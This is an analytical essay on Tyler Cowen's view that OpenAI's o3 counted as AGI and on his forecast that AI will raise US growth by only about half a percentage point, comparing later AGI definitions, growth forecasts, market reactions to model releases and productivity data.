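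Later models have passed the human average by a wide margin. Between July and October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 was 96.5 percent. Forecasters gave a 75 percent chance of a score above 94.4 percent, so the record was probably already close to that. The post had predicted that models would be only "somewhat better" within two years. By the post's own reasoning, the new scores remove this argument against today's models being AGI, though they don't show that the models are AGI.

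Forecasters disagree about how informative such scores are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect AGI late either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks reveal little about AGI. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

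### Later definitions and later claims

Some later definitions of AGI set a much higher bar than Cowen did. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a survey of LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Part of the survey's definition is that a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The survey asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the experts' median answer was 2050. The question combines a written standard with something like Cowen's recognition test, but requires a majority of the panel to recognise AGI. o3 fails the written standard because it could not do most of the work of even one occupation unattended.

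In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and APPS, published *A Definition of AGI* with his colleagues. The paper scores AI systems on a scale instead of setting a pass mark. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 percent each, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60. o3 was released between the two and would presumably score between them, well short of AGI. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and o3 would probably have done no better.

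A scale suits an uneven system like o3 because it shows where the gaps are, but giving its ten parts equal weight is arbitrary. A system that could not form lasting memories might still score 90 percent, even though a person with the same condition would struggle to keep almost any job.

Some scholars have since gone further than Cowen in arguing that AGI is here. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* comment that by reasonable standards AI already has human-level general intelligence. They said general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual person has either. By that standard, o3's trouble with tic-tac-toe and the surgeon riddle would not disqualify it. But they were writing about AI ten months after o3's release, and their argument does not single out 16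 April 2025, the day o3 was released. If broad competence with some odd failures is enough, GPT-4 may have qualified two years before o3.

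## Why Cowen expected AGI to change growth so little

Ten weeks before he called o3 AGI, Cowen explained on his blog why he did not expect AI to set off an economic boom. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) estimated that AI would raise annual growth by half a percentage point, which he called "very much a guess". That would lift US growth from its long-run average of about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. He said none of his views came from "pessimism about the capabilities of AI models".

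Cowen could announce AGI in April without raising his growth forecast because he used the term to mean a system that beats most experts on most matters, and he did not think a shortage of expert answers was holding back the economy. His claim and his forecast are harder to reconcile under OpenAI's definition, because a machine that did most paid work on its own would depend less on people learning to use it.

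An extra half a percentage point of growth is easy to miss in any one year. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2.5 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. The faster one is about 5 percent larger after 10 years and 16 percent larger after 30. Cowen wrote that compounding would make the world "very different a few decades out", but the slower economy would reach the faster one's 30-year size just seven or eight years later. If the world looks very different by then, most of the difference will be in things that GDP measures badly. Cowen made roughly that point to Sana, saying that a cure for pancreatic cancer has an infinite price until somebody discovers it and a finite one afterwards, and that it is very hard to turn that fall into a growth rate.

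### Cost disease, bottlenecks and the O-ring

The February post begins with what economists call cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes four people as long as it did two centuries ago, but their wages have to keep up with wages in industries where machines have raised output. Live music therefore gets more expensive, and over time the sectors that improve least take up a larger share of the economy. Cowen puts government, higher education, non-profits and much of health care in this group. He told Sana that these sectors make up 40 to 50 percent of the American economy.

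Cost disease alone cannot explain a boost of only half a percentage point. If half the economy gained nothing from AI, the other half would have to grow only one point faster to add half a point overall, and many people in the industry expect far more than that. Cowen's other reasons have to explain why growth would also be slow in the half that does gain from AI.

One reason Cowen gave is that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he wrote, the limit would be how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Energy and employees who hate AI can also be bottlenecks. He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an earlier interview that as intelligence gets cheaper, other constraints become more limiting and additional intelligence is worth less.

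The O-ring model is an extreme version of this, describing work in which the worst performer determines overall performance. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen's example is a basketball team with one bad defender, which lets the opponent keep taking open shots.

For example, suppose a job has four steps, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. AI does three steps at 0.9, and a person does the fourth at 0.6.

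| Quality of the three AI steps | Quality of the human step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 (AI takes over the step) | 0.96 |

Output can never exceed 0.6 while the human step stays at 0.6. The second improvement in the AI removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors but adds less than 3 percent to output.

But the first improvement adds a third to output, which would raise growth by almost three points a year if it arrived over ten years. The O-ring model explains why the benefits of better AI run out, but not why they would be small to begin with. Cowen's forecast also depends on AI spreading slowly. He points out that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to be faster, but he told Sana that start-ups will often have to displace existing institutions, which can take a generation.

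Cowen's critics would challenge the last row of the table, because his conclusion depends on AI not taking over the human step. Sana's interviewer raised this with him, using call centres as an example. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy outside places like Hyderabad. He expected some sectors to run on AI alone, but not most of the economy in the next 20 or 30 years.

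### Where half a point comes from

These reasons all support a low estimate, but not half a percentage point specifically. For that figure, Cowen relied mainly on history. He wrote that American growth has stayed remarkably close to 2 percent through a depression, several major wars and a complete change of technology. He admitted that he could not model this satisfactorily, but thought nobody should be confident in a forecast far from 2 percent without first explaining why growth has been so steady.

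Patel had asked what Cowen would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day be 10 or 100 times faster. A farmer who dismissed this would have had a much longer record of steady growth to rely on, and he would have been wrong. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree that it would take a long time. That is a fair answer about timing, but it means accepting that a long record of steady growth can end.

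His more specific precedent is the software boom of 1995 to 1998. He told Sana that it raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He accepts that AI is far better than 1990s software, but thinks adoption is the limit in both cases. Other estimates of that boom are similar or somewhat higher. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits broadband with about one percentage point of growth in the late 1990s.

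He has repeated the figure many times. In a May 2026 keynote, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, he again forecast a rise from 2 percent to 2.5. TBPN Digest's July 2025 summary gave the figure as half a point "per quarter", which would mean about two points a year. This is almost certainly a slip, because in January 2026 TBPN Digest reported half a point of *annual* growth, with a full point possible.

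Cowen has changed his view of what an extra half point of growth would achieve more than he has changed the estimate itself. In January 2026, according to TBPN Digest, he expected several years of roughly 7 percent inflation to erode the national debt, and thought avoiding that would take a full point of extra growth. By May he was telling his audience that growth of 2.5 percent would bring the debt to a manageable level.

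### Is the estimate too low?

Mowshowitz thought Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth made sense only if AI would not advance much beyond its current form. Cowen flatly rejected that assumption in his February post, so either Cowen underrates what capable AI would do or Mowshowitz underrates the obstacles.

The disagreement is partly about what AI resembles. If it is like a vast number of extra workers whom companies can copy at will, standard growth models predict very fast growth. Cowen wrote that AI is partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher productivity, but is more like *Star Trek* technology landing in the backyard, which people then have to work out how to use. He concluded that the usual growth models "will not give us reliable answers". That gives him a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, but it also leaves his own estimate of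 half a percentage point without a model to support it.

Most economists seem to agree with Cowen. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the 69 economists gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid progress by 2030, including AI that could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that case, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 7 percent.

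In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), Cowen called these the best estimates available for some time to come. He also highlighted a finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts. That counts against Mowshowitz's reading, because it suggests that most people who expect modest growth do not expect modest AI. But a survey of economists cannot establish that their forecasts are right, and the economists may share Cowen's attachment to the historical record.

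Others accept his reasoning but arrive at much higher growth estimates. Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities is already under way and that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark* (Cowen, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave reasons very like Cowen's own. He expected the fast-growing part of the economy to start small and robots to struggle with the physical world. Cowen replied that 5 percent would be his upper bound.

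| Forecaster | Where and when | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | United States | 2.5%, at most 5% |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | United States, 2030 | 2.5% |
| The same economists, if AI progress is very rapid | United States, 2050 | 3.5% |
| Clark, to Cowen | United States, in ten years | 3% to 5% |
| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies, next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% |
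| Metaculus | World, five years after AGI | About 7.4% |
| Anthropic's three scenarios, in Bennett School of Public Policy | Potential GDP growth | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |

The Metaculus figure comes from only 35 forecasters, whose answers varied widely, and world growth is usually higher than American growth. Even so, the table shows that slow institutions and physical bottlenecks are compatible with growth of 4 or 5 percent. Cowen's reasons make a strong case against growth of 20 or 30 percent, which he called "absurd" when talking to Clark, but a much weaker case for expecting 2.5 percent rather than 4 percent.

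### Narayanan and Kapoor on AGI as a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, agree with most of what Cowen says about diffusion. In an essay that mentions his verdict on o3, they point out that electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent and was remarkable because it lasted.

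They conclude that AGI is not a milestone. The first nuclear weapon was one, because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They regard OpenAI's definition as a category mistake, since whether AI outperforms people at most paid work depends on what people allow it to do. For instance, an AI system cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients.

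Narayanan and Kapoor thought it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, but said this reveals more about the term than about the model. They also used o3's release as evidence against the idea that people will recognize AGI when they see it, because some users saw a step change and others a marginal improvement.

This criticism is more awkward for Cowen than the complaint that o3 was too weak, because he agreed that AGI was "not much of a social event per se" yet still proposed a date for it. If little follows from AGI's arrival, the date is useful mainly for settling old bets about when it would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor allow one possible exception, which is that AI might speed up AI research without limit and so cause sudden changes. They doubt this will happen, and they say that AGI could exist long before or after that point.

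Cowen's February post creates a further problem for his April test. To explain the O-ring model, he told his readers that they were "not smart enough to notice directly" how much better a future model called o5 would be than o3. If so, asking a model lots of questions stops being informative once its answers are better than the user can judge. The test might still detect that a model has passed *some* threshold, but that threshold depends on the user's own knowledge. Somebody who expected AGI to be far above it could not use the test to tell whether o3 was AGI.

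The remark may have been too strong. By August 2025 Cowen had noticed that GPT-5 was better than o3, so he could still recognize improvements beyond o3. The test therefore still works for comparing models, but this also means he could see a good deal of room for improvement over the model he had called AGI.

### What securities prices did

On 16 April, Cowen predicted that securities prices would not move significantly. That day, the S&P 500 lost 2.2 percent, the Nasdaq 3.1 percent and the chipmaker Nvidia 7 percent, as Ivanova (2025) reported in *Stocks slide deeper into the red after Fed chair's 'stagflation' warning*. However, Nvidia had just disclosed that limits on exports to China would cost it $5.5 billion, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had warned that tariffs could bring higher inflation and slower growth. These events can explain the losses without o3, but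 the losses don't confirm Cowen's prediction, because they would have hidden a modest reaction to o3.

Averaging over many releases gives a better test, since unrelated news tends to cancel out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It compared movements in prices and interest rates around those dates with movements around thousands of random sets of dates. The sample does not include o3, but it does include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3.

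Around releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's stock mostly behaved as they did around random dates, which is consistent with Cowen's view. But yields on long-term US government bonds, the interest rates investors accept for lending to the government, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The result is statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for 30 once Andrews and Farboodi correct for the number of bonds they tested.

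The fall in yields is surprising because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so expectations of rapid growth should push interest rates up. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg (2026) interviewed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, suggested that the releases had on average disappointed investors. Yet yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner, which is odd if investors were disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi also consider that the gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save heavily and buy safe bonds. Their simplest model implies that a typical release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the boost Cowen predicts, but they do not settle on an explanation.

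So investors do seem to respond to new models, which makes "already priced in" too simple, but nothing in the bond market suggests a boom. Cowen had cited calm markets as one reason to expect slow change. According to TBPN Digest, he noted in July 2025 that Nvidia was worth $4 trillion while most other companies traded at normal multiples of their earnings. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra point of growth should raise real interest rates by about a point. Prices can therefore help rule out growth of 10 percent, but half a point of extra growth would be hard to distinguish from none.

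Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since tested Cowen's prediction twice more by declaring that AGI had arrived. Nvidia's shares fell by 0.3 percent when he first said so in March 2026, and by 2 percent after he said it again in September about OpenAI's Astra. Shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15 percent after the second declaration. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, which concerns one company's prospects rather than AGI.

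Some investors had also lost out by believing that AI was already "priced in". Cowen had challenged people worried about AI to make predictions one could invest in. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) replied that their advice to him had been mostly bullish, such as to buy Nvidia, and had paid off well. One good trade is weak evidence that the market had at some stage underestimated AI. The market may also have overestimated the profits. In November 2026, doubts about how companies would finance their data centres contributed to Wall Street's worst week since April 2025, according to Mazzola (2026), in *November Nightmare on Wall Street*.

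### Growth and productivity so far

The American economy grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, close to Cowen's forecast but also to what it might have grown without AI. Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a more direct measure of what AI might be adding. It was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 3.6 percent for the same quarter because it reports the change from the previous quarter at an annual rate.

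The bureau's earlier releases, beginning with *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026), show how erratic the quarterly rate is. The revised figures for the end of 2025 come from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

| Quarter | Change on previous quarter, annual rate | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025, first estimate | 4.9% | 1.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
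| Q4 2025, first estimate | 2.8% | 2.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Q4 2025, revised | 1.8% | 2.5% | Used Car News |
| Q2 2026, first estimate | 1.4% | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Q3 2026, first estimate | 3.6% | 2.1% | Newsroom America, Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The quarterly growth rate ranges from 1.4 to 4.9 percent, and the revision to the last quarter of 2025 was a full percentage point, twice the effect Cowen predicts. The yearly changes are steadier but show no clear acceleration.

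Even a run of good figures would not show that AI had caused them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably reflects factors older than generative AI. It also describes a boom in data centre investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one later uses it productively, so the boom can raise growth for a few years without making other firms more productive. Productivity figures also miss some gains. Cowen told Sana that when AI cuts the time to write a memo from four hours to ten minutes, employees often take the saved time as leisure.

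More years of GDP data will help less than one might hope. If growth would average exactly 2 percent without AI and varied randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a ten-year average would be 1.5 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.47 points. That is almost as large as the half-point effect, which would take 36 years to reach twice the standard error. A decade of growth at 10 percent would quickly refute Cowen, but an error of half a point in either direction could take decades to show in the GDP figures.

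Cowen also told Sana that he would immediately raise his estimate if he saw the most inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to build AI into what they do. He thought this highly unlikely, and said that universities were still arguing about students who use AI to cheat.
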